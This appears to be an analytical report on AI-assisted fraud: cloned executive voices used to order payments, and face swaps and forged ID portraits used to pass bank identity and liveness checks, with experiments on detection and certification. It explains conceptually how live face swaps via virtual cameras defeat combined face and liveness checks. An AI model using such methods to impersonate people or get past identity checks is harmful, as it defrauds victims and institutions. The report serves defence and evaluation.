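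Molesini relied on more kinds of evidence: the tone of the message, the voice of a lawyer he knew, and documents that looked like those of a real acquisition. The lawyer's call made up for the unfamiliar number, and the headed paper made an informal request on WhatsApp look like legal business. The fraudsters apparently cloned the lawyer's voice and not Messina's, perhaps because they expected Molesini to know his chief executive's voice too well, or perhaps only because a lawyer was the natural person to send the papers.

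Agreement between a message and a call is strong evidence only if they come from independent sources. Suppose Molesini thought each had a 10% chance of being fake. If they were independent, both would be fake only 1% of the time. But if one gang would have sent both, a fake message would come with a fake call, and the chance that both are fake would still be 10%. The call would then raise Molesini's confidence without making the message any more likely to be real.

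The fraudsters used their message to the head of treasury to get past a stronger safeguard. Two people had to act before the money could leave, one to request the payments and another to arrange them, and the fraudsters gave each a separate reason to trust the other. The treasury head heard from the real Molesini and authenticated him correctly, but he wrongly accepted the earlier message as evidence that the chief executive wanted the payments.

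### An old plot with a new voice

Fraudsters were impersonating executives in much the same way long before they could clone voices. Williams found the Fideuram suspect's name in the records of a US case that ended in 2018 with a 43-month sentence, though the matching name proves nothing about the suspect. The gang in that case posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire over a million dollars for "secret" takeovers.

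The fraud against the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, which il Giornale lists among the precedents with a loss of €18 million, is an even closer parallel. The Economic Times reported in January 2019 that the head of the group's Indian subsidiary received emails that seemed to come from the chief executive in Italy. In conference calls about a confidential acquisition in China, several people then posed as the chief executive, other managers and a Swiss lawyer, and the subsidiary sent the money to Hong Kong. The scheme had nearly all the elements of the later frauds, but the fraudsters seem to have used ordinary actors rather than AI.

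Fraudsters had already faked a familiar face on video calls without AI. From 2015 a gang posed as France's defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for secret ransom money. In some video calls a man wore a silicone mask of the minister. The gang took more than €50 million, and a Paris court jailed some of its members in 2020. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported that another gang tried almost the same story in Italy in 2025, using an AI-generated voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and claiming that kidnappers were holding journalists in the Middle East. The businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered.

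This kind of fraud does not require AI, and the size of the Fideuram loss does not show that AI made it worse. Il Post notes that nearly €100 million was a normal sum for such a deal and well within Fideuram's means. A gang that had fooled the same chairman with a human mimic could have asked for just as much.

A clone lets a fraudster impersonate someone the victim knows well. An actor on a conference call can pass as an executive the listener has met twice, but would struggle to pass as a close colleague. A gang staging a whole meeting of familiar people would need several gifted mimics and good masks. With clones, it needs only recordings, which it can find in senior people's interviews and company videos.

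There is a strong case that the AI forgery mattered at Arup, because the employee had already suspected the message and the fraud might well have failed without the video. Its effect at Fideuram is harder to judge. Molesini found the message persuasive despite the wrong number, and Williams regards the text message to the treasury head, which needed no AI, as the decisive confirmation. The call may have settled Molesini's remaining doubts, or he may not have had many. Il Giornale, writing about Fideuram, calls the cloned voice a qualitative leap beyond the earlier frauds, but that description fits Arup better.

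### Listening harder does not help much

Staff trained to spot synthetic voices may find little to notice. Barrington and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips had the same speaker and, separately, whether a voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that even that may be optimistic. Its listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of genuine recordings to be real people. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 52% of the time. A clerk who judged voices as they did and hung up on everyone who sounded artificial would reject 38% of genuine callers and accept 58% of clones.

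A clerk who knows the director's voice and can ask him questions might do better than these listeners. But the listeners knew that some of the clips were synthetic and their only task was to spot them, while an employee who thinks her chief executive is waiting for a payment is concentrating on account numbers.

### A question about a book

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that in July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the carmaker's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unknown number, concerned a big acquisition and asked for a confidentiality agreement. The executive then received a call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another number because the matter was so sensitive.

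The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call ended there, and Ferrari lost nothing.

Something in the voice made him suspicious, and the question he asked exposed the impostor. Answering it required knowledge that Vigna had and that a better voice model would not have supplied. One failed attempt can't show how often such questions work, especially as companies seldom publicise the attempts they stop. Still, the call is worth comparing with the one at Fideuram because the two began in much the same way.

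Asking the caller something an impostor should not know takes seconds, making it the quickest control, but it is also the least reliable. A thief may have found the answer in an interview or in emails. The real executive may also forget it, and then the clerk has to refuse a genuine order or make an exception. Agreeing on a password in advance saves the clerk from having to think of a good question, but people who use a password once a year tend to forget it too.

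Calling back is stronger because the employee chooses the channel. She hangs up and dials a number that the company had on file before the request arrived. To beat this check, even a fraudster who could copy the director's voice perfectly would have to control the director's phone or the company's directory. Molesini could have called the real Messina and still kept the deal secret from everyone else, as the fraudsters demanded.

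The delay is a few minutes if the executive answers and perhaps most of a day if he is on a long flight. For a company that makes 20 large payments a month to new accounts, ten minutes on each adds up to just over three hours a month. The difficult case is a real emergency, when the executive can't be reached and the deal closes that afternoon. A rule that allows exceptions for urgent deals wouldn't stop these frauds, because every one of the fraudsters claimed the deal was urgent.

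Requiring a second approver can add more delay, from minutes to a working day if the right person is away, and means another person learns about a confidential deal. The Fideuram case shows that this adds little protection if the approver only asks whether the first person made the request. The approver has to confirm the order directly with its supposed author, over a channel the approver chooses. For Fideuram's treasury head, that meant ringing the chief executive on a known number. Holding each payment for two days without calling anyone would probably have achieved nothing, because Banco BPI could not have raised the alarm about money that had not yet arrived.

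## Accounts opened or taken over with a forged selfie

Fideuram's chairman could compare the voice on the phone with his memory of a lawyer he knew. A bank that opens accounts online has never met the applicant, so it compares her face with the photo on an identity document, which she also supplies. A fraudster can forge the face, the document or both.

### From a document and a selfie to an account

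The law requires banks to verify the identity of new customers, largely to prevent money laundering. Banks call this KYC, for "know your customer", or eKYC when it happens online. In eKYC, the applicant photographs her passport, identity card or driving licence, and software looks for signs that the document is fake. She then takes a selfie or a short video of her face. One program compares her face with the portrait on the document, and another runs a liveness check. Some banks have staff review doubtful applications, and some services conduct the check over live video.

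*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process in which the app also reads the document's chip, if it has one. The chip can hold a portrait with the issuing state's digital signature, which lets the app detect any change to the picture. A photograph of a card has no such signature, so the bank's software has to judge from the printing and layout whether someone has altered the portrait.

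### How one video passes both checks

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the face checks as two functions. Face verification checks whether the portrait on the document and a frame of the applicant's video appear to show the same person. Liveness detection checks whether the whole video appears to show a live person. The system accepts the applicant only if both checks pass.

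Suppose a thief has stolen someone's identity card. If the checks work as designed and his forgeries are good, he can expect these results:

| What the thief submits | FV | LD | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen card and his own face | NotVerified | Detected | Rejected |
| The stolen card and a printed photo of the victim | Verified | NotDetected | Rejected |
| The stolen card and a live face swap | Verified | Detected | Accepted |
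| The card with his own portrait forged onto it, and his own face | Verified | Detected | Accepted |

In a live face swap, software replaces the thief's face with the victim's as he moves. It takes the victim's features from the portrait on the ID card, so face verification returns "Verified". If the app prompts the thief to turn his head, the victim's face turns in the video, so liveness detection returns "Detected".

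Requiring both checks made sense when hardly anyone but the cardholder could show the right face and move it on request. But neither check tests whether the face and the movement belong to the same person. Rantahalvari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a single photograph could be enough to animate a face and get past representative commercial liveness checks. A thief with a stolen card already has a photograph of the victim, because it is printed on the card.

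A signed portrait on a chip would stop a thief who forges his own picture onto the card, but not one who leaves the genuine portrait alone and uses a face swap. Amada and colleagues propose a detector that looks for small jumps in the apparent identity of the face, both between frames and against the document's portrait, which they assume is genuine. It would miss a thief who forges the card and shows his own face, because his video isn't synthetic.

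Real checks make mistakes and real face swaps have flaws, so the table can't show how often an attack works. The next section describes a 2026 experiment that measured how well liveness checks detect live face swaps.

### Hong Kong: one approved loan from at least twenty face swaps

In August 2023 Hong Kong police said they had broken up a gang that used face swaps to apply for loans. It was the first time they had found criminals deceiving financial institutions this way, according to Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*. The gang had at least eight stolen identity cards, along with false proofs of address and income. Police first announced six arrests, and the total later reached nine.

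The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes the gang as using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans involving HK$200,000. Press reports of the police briefing attribute only part of that sum to face swaps. Lo reports at least 20 applications that used the technology, one of which succeeded. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* gives the totals for the whole scheme. Subtracting Lo's figures from these totals gives the middle row of this table.

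| Loan applications | Number | Approved | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a face swap | at least 20 | 1 | HK$70,000 |
| Without one | about 70 | 3 | about HK$130,000 |
| All | up to 90 | 4 | HK$200,000 |

About 5% of the applications with a face swap succeeded, compared with about 4% of those without one. There were too few approvals for this difference to be meaningful, and the lenders may have refused some applications for ordinary credit reasons. Most of the money came from stolen cards and false papers, without forged video.

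The reports also differ on how many bank accounts the gang opened. The Standard says 54 and Fox News says 20. The Standard also says the gang applied to 20 banks and lenders, so the lower figure may come from confusing the number of institutions with the number of accounts.

### Face videos collected by a malicious app

Criminals can also get a victim to record the face video for them. *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, published by the Singapore cybersecurity company Group-IB, describes GoldPickaxe, phone malware that came to light in 2024. In Thailand, criminals disguised it as government apps, including one for pensions. The apps prompted victims to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and intercepted their text messages.

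A criminal can use this material to try to get into an account the victim already has, so GoldPickaxe attacks authentication rather than identity proofing. Thailand announced a policy on facial verification for banking in March 2023 and enforced it by July. Group-IB found the earliest traces of GoldPickaxe in October, so the criminals seem to have adapted within about three months.

Group-IB had not observed a documented case of anyone using the stolen faces to get into an account. But the Thai police confirmed that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to pass the checks. Group-IB says the criminals used face-swapping services to make deepfakes. The police statement, as Group-IB reports it, could also describe criminals simply replaying the victim's own video, which would contain no synthetic face for a detector to find.

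The evidence for Vietnam is weaker. Group-IB had no direct evidence that GoldPickaxe was circulating there, but inferred it from a news report about a Vietnamese victim who lost more than $40,000 after scanning their face for a malicious app. In July 2026 the Bangladeshi government's computer emergency team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, warned in *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026) that the software was active again.

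### An Indonesian lender and a multiplication error

In late August 2024 an Indonesian financial institution reported deepfake fraud in its mobile app and asked Group-IB to investigate. Fraudsters had obtained victims' identity documents, altered features such as clothing and hairstyle in the photos, and used the altered photos to get past the face and liveness checks for loan applications. Some carried out injection attacks with a virtual camera, software that feeds an app prepared video.

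Group-IB identified more than 1,100 attempts and a similar number of fraudulent accounts. They came from 45 devices, or about 24 accounts per device. Many of the Android "devices" seem to have been copies of the app running on a single phone, so the real number is probably lower, and a small group could have done all of it.

The victim's own complaint makes this stronger evidence than most vendor statistics. But Group-IB doesn't say how many of the loans the lender paid out, and its estimate of the national damage, $138.5 million over three months, is unreliable. It starts from a fraud rate of 0.05%, about 1,000 cases among the lender's two million users. It applies this to 166.2 million Indonesians who might seek a loan and assumes an average loan of $5,000:

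0.0005 × 166,200,000 × $5,000 = $415.5 million

The published estimate is exactly a third of that. Group-IB may have divided a three-month total by three to get a monthly figure, then labelled it as the total. The corrected figure would still not be a good estimate, because it assumes that every adult in the country faces the same rate of fraud as one lender's app users, and that every attempt ends with a loan paid out in full.

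Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports a later Group-IB count of 8,065 attempts to bypass one institution's liveness checks between January and August 2025. That is about 1,000 a month, but this figure also counts attempts rather than successes.

### Changing the document to fit the face

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports that banks must file about suspicious activity. FinCEN (2024) said in a November alert that it had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving forged identity documents. Criminals altered a real picture or generated a new one, then combined it with stolen or invented personal details to create what FinCEN calls a "synthetic identity".

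Its analysis found that criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were AI-generated. They used the accounts to receive and launder money from other crimes, including cheque fraud, loan fraud and scams that trick people into making payments. This is good evidence that such accounts exist, because it comes from many banks' reports rather than one company's product. But banks report suspicions, and the alert doesn't give the number of cases or the amount of money involved.

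FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks but accepts that criminals may generate convincing responses. A human reviewer can look for clues outside the face. An applicant may blame repeated technical glitches or ask to switch to another communication method. The portrait may look decades younger than the stated date of birth, or appear in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

From September 2024 to April 2025, a Hong Kong gang used AI to blend its members' features with the portraits on lost identity cards, according to police, who arrested 22 people. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) dates the arrests to October 2025. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reports that the gang uploaded the altered cards with selfies, passed the identity checks, opened accounts and applied for loans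 and credit cards. A blended portrait can match the fraudster's selfie while keeping some resemblance to the cardholder, which may help if someone compares it with another picture of the cardholder.

The owners had reported the cards lost. A bank able to check card numbers against a current list of lost cards could have refused the applications, no matter how good the portraits were.

Police suspect the group of laundering more than HK$190 million (about US$24 million). That sum may include money from other crimes, so it is a poor measure of what forged selfies cost the banks. *AI Deepfakes Merged Scammers Faces On Stolen Identities*, a post on the fraud analyst's blog Frank on Fraud, describes a similar sum as stolen from victims. It also mentions 21 lost cards and 44 account applications, but those figures may belong to a separate case.

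The clearest court record is the case of a Ukrainian man who pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to running OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, customers generated at least about 10,000 of them between 2021 and 2024. They could choose a driving licence from any US state or a passport from about 56 other countries, and make the picture look like a scan or a photograph of the document on a table. The site offered discounts on bulk orders, with packages of up to 1,000.

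The prosecutors said the pictures let people bypass KYC checks. The man agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, and the court scheduled his sentencing for June 2026. Group-IB calls OnlyFake an "AI-powered" generator, but the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI. The guilty plea establishes that there was a large trade in forged documents, regardless of which software produced them.

### Phone lines, public services and digital certificates

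Brazilian police have reported several large cases. In October 2024 the civil police of the Federal District acted against a gang that had made more than 550 attempts on bank customers' accounts, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025). The gang used leaked personal data and deepfakes to open new accounts in the victims' names and to register phones as if they belonged to the victims.

In May 2025 the Federal Police acted against another gang, which had entered about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the government's portal for public services. Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, lists its methods as deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks. Since a mask requires no AI, the 3,000 accounts can't all be counted as AI fraud.

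A third Brazilian gang used deepfakes to pass phone companies' face checks, took over victims' phone lines and then got into their financial accounts, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. A bank that sends login codes by text message depends on the phone company's face check, even if the bank doesn't use face checks itself.

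In August 2026, police in Spain announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates. People use these certificates to authenticate online and to sign documents with legal force. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he used deepfake tools and altered photographs, and built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of real documents during live video checks. His face-swapping software then briefly failed and showed his own face to the camera. It is unclear how many certificates he obtained, but each one could have let him act as the victim with other organisations that never saw the video.

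Israeli police arrested a 20-year-old in June 2026 on suspicion of using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open bank accounts in dozens of people's names. Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026) describes the impersonation only in general terms, so the case may not have involved forged faces. As in the Spanish case, the evidence is a report of an arrest, not a conviction.

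### Growth figures from companies that sell detection

These cases show that criminals have opened or entered accounts with forged faces and documents, but not how quickly the crime is growing. Most growth figures come from companies that sell detection or identity checks. Entrust, for example, reported a 165% annual rise in deepfake detections, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026).

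Detections can rise without any change in criminals' behaviour. Suppose a company doubles its yearly identity checks and improves its software to catch 53% of forgeries instead of 40%. Its detections will rise by 165% even if forgeries make up the same share of applications. To measure growth in attacks, the company would have to publish the number of checks, keep the definition of a deepfake constant and re-examine old applications with the new software.

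BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* cites a 2,137% rise in three years. The figure comes from Signicat, another identity company, which based it on responses from 1,200 people in European finance and payments. A rise that large, to about 22 times the starting number, could mean an increase from three attempts to 67 or from 3,000 to 67,000, and these would call for very different responses.

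A Hong Kong legislator cited a similar statistic in 2024, from a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in the first quarter. The police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. One was the 2023 loan gang, another was the Arup fraud, and the third also involved a fake executive in a video meeting. Both figures could be right, because the study may have counted blocked attempts while the police counted crimes.

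Official figures can also be too broad. Indonesia's financial regulator recorded 1,379 AI-related fraud cases from late 2024 to mid-2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Financial Scams Surge in Indonesia, Over 1,300 Cases Reported* (2026). These include cloned voices and fake trading robots, so it is hard to tell from the total how common forged selfies are. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026) reports that Indian authorities warned in June 2026 that criminals were using deepfakes to pass face and liveness checks. The warning is evidence that criminals use the method, but not of how often they do.

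### Successful frauds are the hardest to count

The problem could still be large even though the growth figures are exaggerated. As with cloned voices, a forgery that gets through looks like a genuine customer in the bank's records, so it isn't counted unless the bank looks at the account again. FinCEN found that banks often discovered forged documents only when they reviewed the account-opening papers a second time, sometimes because of suspicious activity on the account.

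Hong Kong's records show the delay. The government's *LCQ21*, another reply to a legislator, lists three deepfake frauds for January to November 2024, all involving fake employees or online dating. But the police later said that the gang with the blended portraits had been operating since September of that year. The police may also classify an altered identity card as forgery rather than a deepfake.

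FinCEN has tried to make American reports easier to find by asking banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD". The term helps only when a bank suspects a deepfake. A lender that never hears from a borrower again may write the loan off as bad debt.

### Who is harmed and who notices

When a criminal takes money from an existing account, the owner is likely to notice and complain. She may still have trouble proving that she wasn't the person in the video, but at least she and the account provider know something is wrong.

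When a criminal opens an account in someone else's name, the victim may not know about it until a lender demands repayment or refuses her a loan because of an unpaid debt. She then has to prove that she never borrowed the money, although the lender bears the loss, at least initially. The lender and the victim may discover the fraud months apart. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) counts both individuals and institutions among those at risk from forged faces.

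When an identity is entirely synthetic, there may be no impersonated person to complain. A missed loan payment at least gives the lender something to investigate, but if the criminal uses the account only to launder money from other frauds, the bank may lose nothing. The victims of those frauds are the ones harmed, and they may have no connection with the bank that accepted the selfie.

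## Can a liveness check expose a live face swap? An experiment from 2026

A live face swap makes the thief's face match the portrait on a stolen identity card, so the bank depends on its liveness check to stop the thief. In a passive check, the applicant does nothing special while software searches the video for signs of synthesis, such as a seam around the face, unnatural skin texture or flicker between frames. Active checks require the applicant to turn her head, smile or cover an eye, and the software confirms that she did so in time.

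A randomly chosen instruction stops a recording, because the person who made it could not know what the bank would ask for. But a simple active check tests only whether a living person has followed the instruction, so an attacker using a live face swap can pass by doing what the bank asks.

The request may still help if it makes the forgery look worse. A swap that is convincing from the front may show flaws when the head turns or a hand crosses the face, and a passive detector can then catch it.

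### One photograph against the services of 2022

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that asking users to move gave little protection on its own. The researchers built a program, LiveBugger, that animated a single photograph of the victim with one of six deepfake methods, and tested it against liveness services from six Chinese technology companies. Other businesses build these services into their apps. Most of the services had no deepfake detector. Against one that required head movements, the best method still passed every check, including the face comparison, in up to 80% of attempts.

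Four of the companies offered a check in which the user reads out digits, and only one of them verified that the lips matched the sound. Another advertised that it did, but accepted a video in which the lips never moved. A deepfake detector could be worse than none. One company's detector passed about 60% of the fakes made with a particular method and only 37% of real videos.

The researchers also tested a few companies outside China. A German company's service accepted 84% of fakes in checks that required no movement and 82% in checks that did. The company had already passed tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks. Older forgeries, such as a replayed video of the victim, hardly ever fooled the Chinese services.

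The companies confirmed the findings, and one announced that it was working on deepfake detection. Face-swapping software has also improved since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's services fail.

### 108 sessions with six volunteers

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured which requests help a detector catch current face swaps. At Brno University of Technology, six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 attacks (36 and 72 in total). In the attacks, they wore the faces of 24 other people, matched to them by gender and ethnic group. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion, both publicly available tools. The forged video reached the system through a virtual camera, which makes these injection attacks.

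In each session, the participant held still for two seconds, then performed five, six or nine actions in random order. A published passive detector scored the video throughout. The researchers used it as released, without training it on either tool's output, so they were in much the same position as a bank when a new face-swapping tool appears.

The study reports most results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

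The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions in a session. Pairing each of the 72 attacks with each of the 36 genuine sessions gives 2,592 pairs, so the detector ranked about 316 pairs wrongly in the first case and about 31 in the second.

The results for single actions are less impressive:

| What the volunteer did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
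|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single kind of action comes close to 0.988. A detector's score for a few seconds of video is noisy, and averaging five or more scores removes much of the noise, so some of the improvement may come from watching the applicant for longer. The experiment had no sessions in which people held still for as long as the actions took, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of longer observation from the effect of the actions themselves.

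Head movements look like the best choice against both tools, but with six volunteers the gains could be chance. The clearest difference was a drop in AUC against FaceFusion, from 0.910 to 0.840, when volunteers covered part of their face. The researchers ran FaceFusion with an option that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, so the hand in the video was real and gave the detector little to find. They did not repeat the test with the option off, so they can't be sure that it explains the drop. They also made eight such comparisons without adjusting for the number, which makes one apparent effect less surprising.

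Even so, the result shows the risk of choosing requests by intuition. Covering the face seems an obvious way to disrupt a face swap, and earlier research reported that it worked. But tool developers had a reason to fix the problem, because people who use face swaps for entertainment also put their hands in front of their faces. A bank would have to retest its requests whenever the popular tools change.

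### A delay of about a second

Response time also helped distinguish attacks from genuine sessions, without any analysis of the image. The median time to satisfy a request was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower when attacking. Average response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, well above guessing but much lower than the image detector's.

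Timing worked best when the request was to cover the face, with an AUC of 0.800. The image detector did worst on that same request against FaceFusion, so a system that used both might recover some of the lost accuracy.

The delay includes the time the computer took to generate the face and pass it through the virtual camera, and faster equipment would shorten it. Genuine applicants could also easily take an extra second if they have a poor connection or need to read the instruction twice. Firc and colleagues therefore recommend that each service measure its own normal response times before relying on them.

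### Eleven honest applicants for each fraud stopped

The complete system combined the image scores with a requirement to finish every action in time. It accepted 2.8% of attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine users.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank that uses this system, and 1% of them are attackers. The system would stop about 97 of the 100 attackers and turn away 1,100 of the 9,900 honest applicants, or about 11 for each attacker stopped. If only one applicant in 1,000 were an attacker, it would turn away more than 110 honest applicants for each attacker stopped.

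The bank could reject far fewer honest applicants by letting everyone try twice. If the errors were independent, only about 122 honest applicants would fail both times, while the number of attackers who got in would rise from about three to between five and six. The figure of 122 is optimistic, because a webcam or lighting that caused one rejection will probably cause another. The bank would also need another route for applicants who keep failing, such as a visit to a branch, and attackers could try that route too.

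These error rates are based on only six mistakes. The system accepted two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. The 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 10% for the share of attacks accepted and 3% to 26% for the share of genuine users rejected. In the example, the second range means about 300 to 2,600 honest people turned away. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats the sessions as independent when they came from only six people.

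The six volunteers, three men and three women, were between 24 and 51 years old and all from the same broad ethnic group, so the experiment could not detect differences between ethnic groups. It was also too small to reliably detect a difference between men and women like the one Li and colleagues had found, where one Chinese service recognised 78% of real videos of women as live but only 46% of those of men.

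The researchers also left out sessions in which the volunteer ran out of time, and kept no count of them. A bank's system would reject those applicants, so including them could raise the share of honest users turned away and lower the share of attacks accepted. The 2.8% figure may also overstate the danger because an attacker who passed the liveness check would still have to match the portrait on the document, although LiveBugger's fakes seldom failed that comparison.

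Larger tests provide some evidence that commercial products have similar trouble. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that a test by the US Department of Homeland Security found that both passive and active checks could be effective, but needed to reject fewer genuine users. A later round found wide differences between products, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Liveness checks did far worse than the software that matches a selfie to a document. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of the six active and 12 passive products accepted no attacks. But the products were tested on presentation attacks, so a perfect score does not show that a product would have stopped the injected swaps in Brno.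 Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the department was extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September.

### Asking whether the camera is real

Every attack in the Brno experiment came through a virtual camera, so a system that could recognise virtual cameras might have stopped them all without examining a face.

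*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that works on remote face recognition. A web page requests a change in the camera's picture size and frame rate, times the change, and compares what the camera reports with what it delivers. A virtual camera is often faster because it makes the change in software, while a physical one has to adjust its hardware. No single sign is reliable across all browsers and devices, so the researchers trained a model on the combined results from 32,812 sessions, 2,812 of them attacks.

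The model separates genuine users from attacks fairly well, but not well enough to use at strict settings. When the researchers set it to miss 10% of attacks, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. Missing only 1% of attacks meant rejecting 68.3% of genuine users, and missing only 0.1% meant rejecting 91.7%. The paper describes the most lenient setting as having "good usability", which is generous given that it rejects about one genuine user in seven. The researchers say training on more data noticeably improved the results, but they don't give the figures.

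The data may also make the method look better than it is. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks. A model trained on this data could learn to treat ordinary Linux behaviour as suspicious, which would raise its test score but make it more likely to flag honest Linux users.

A second check adds its own false alarms. Suppose the bank in the earlier example also used this detector at its most lenient setting, rejected anyone who failed either check, and the two checks made their mistakes independently. The number of attackers who got through would fall from about three to fewer than one, but the number of honest applicants turned away would rise from 1,100 to nearly 2,400. The bank would do better to look more closely at applications with a suspicious camera than to refuse them.

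Virtual-camera detection relies on information from the applicant's own device. An attacker controls that device and could, in principle, falsify the information. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think this would take more expertise and effort than it is worth, but that depends on how much an account is worth to a criminal and on nobody selling a ready-made tool. The method also doesn't cover attacks that replace the video at a later point without a virtual camera.

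A phone's motion sensors can also provide evidence, because people move when they take selfies. Rantahalvari and colleagues at the Finnish company Candour recorded data from a phone's motion sensors while 30 people used a commercial identity-checking app. People tended to raise the phone towards the vertical before the picture, hold it fairly still for about a second afterwards, and then tilt it back. These movements would be missing if an attacker injected video into a program that imitates a phone, or showed the video to a phone lying on a table.

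The team tested several detectors on three kinds of simulated attack. Most detectors caught all six cases in which the phone lay still. When someone held the phone in front of another screen, the best detector accepted two of 11 cases (18.2%). The hardest simulation used genuine movements but shifted the moment of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate an injected video that is out of sync with the phone. The detector that did best on this test accepted 67.8% of those cases, and it also accepted 63.6% of the handheld ones. All the recordings were of seated people using one model of phone, and none of the tests involved an actual injection.

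Motion sensing relies on the movement and the video coming from the same event. If an attacker holds a real phone and replaces only the video, the movement is genuine and the sensors detect nothing wrong. The researchers acknowledge this and propose motion as a supporting signal. It requires no effort from the applicant, and their most lenient detectors rejected no genuine users, so a bank could use it to catch careless attacks without adding to the 1,100 people already turned away.

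A camera could also sign each picture with a secret key, much as the issuing state signs the portrait on a passport chip. The bank could then tell whether the picture came from that camera and whether anyone had changed it. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become compulsory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection, so a bank that required it would exclude their owners.

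If cameras signed their pictures, banks would have to do much less guessing to detect virtual cameras. But a bank would have to trust that the manufacturer kept the signing key safe and that no one had tampered with the camera's software. It would also still need a liveness check, because a signature shows only where a picture came from, and a camera would sign a picture of a mask or a screen too.

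### What a laboratory certificate covers

When a company says that a laboratory has tested its liveness check, it usually matters which standard the laboratory used. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test a system against presentation attacks and report the results. It covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes the security of the system as a whole (ISO, 2023). A certificate based on it can show that a product resists photographs, masks and screens, but not that it resists video that bypasses the camera.

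This explains how the German service could pass its tests and then accept more than 80% of LiveBugger's fakes. The laboratory had tested the attacks covered by the standard, which did not include the kind Li and colleagues used. Firc and colleagues reported their results with the standard's two error measures, but noted that attacks through a virtual camera fall outside its scope.

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which covers attacks that replace the captured data before the system analyses the face. It describes separate defences against the injection method, such as a virtual camera, and the injected material, such as a deepfake. Testers must also check that the product accepts legitimate users, because a product could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The specification leaves presentation attacks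 to the ISO standard, so a buyer worried about both kinds of attack needs a product with both certificates. ShareID is one company that has obtained both, according to *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026).

CEN's method scores each attack on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory, explains that a product certified at a given level was tested against attacks up to a certain score. As tools improve, an attack that once took an expert several weeks may take a beginner an afternoon, and its score falls. The laboratory presents this rescoring as a way to keep the method up to date, but it also means that an old certificate may not cover attacks that have since become easy.

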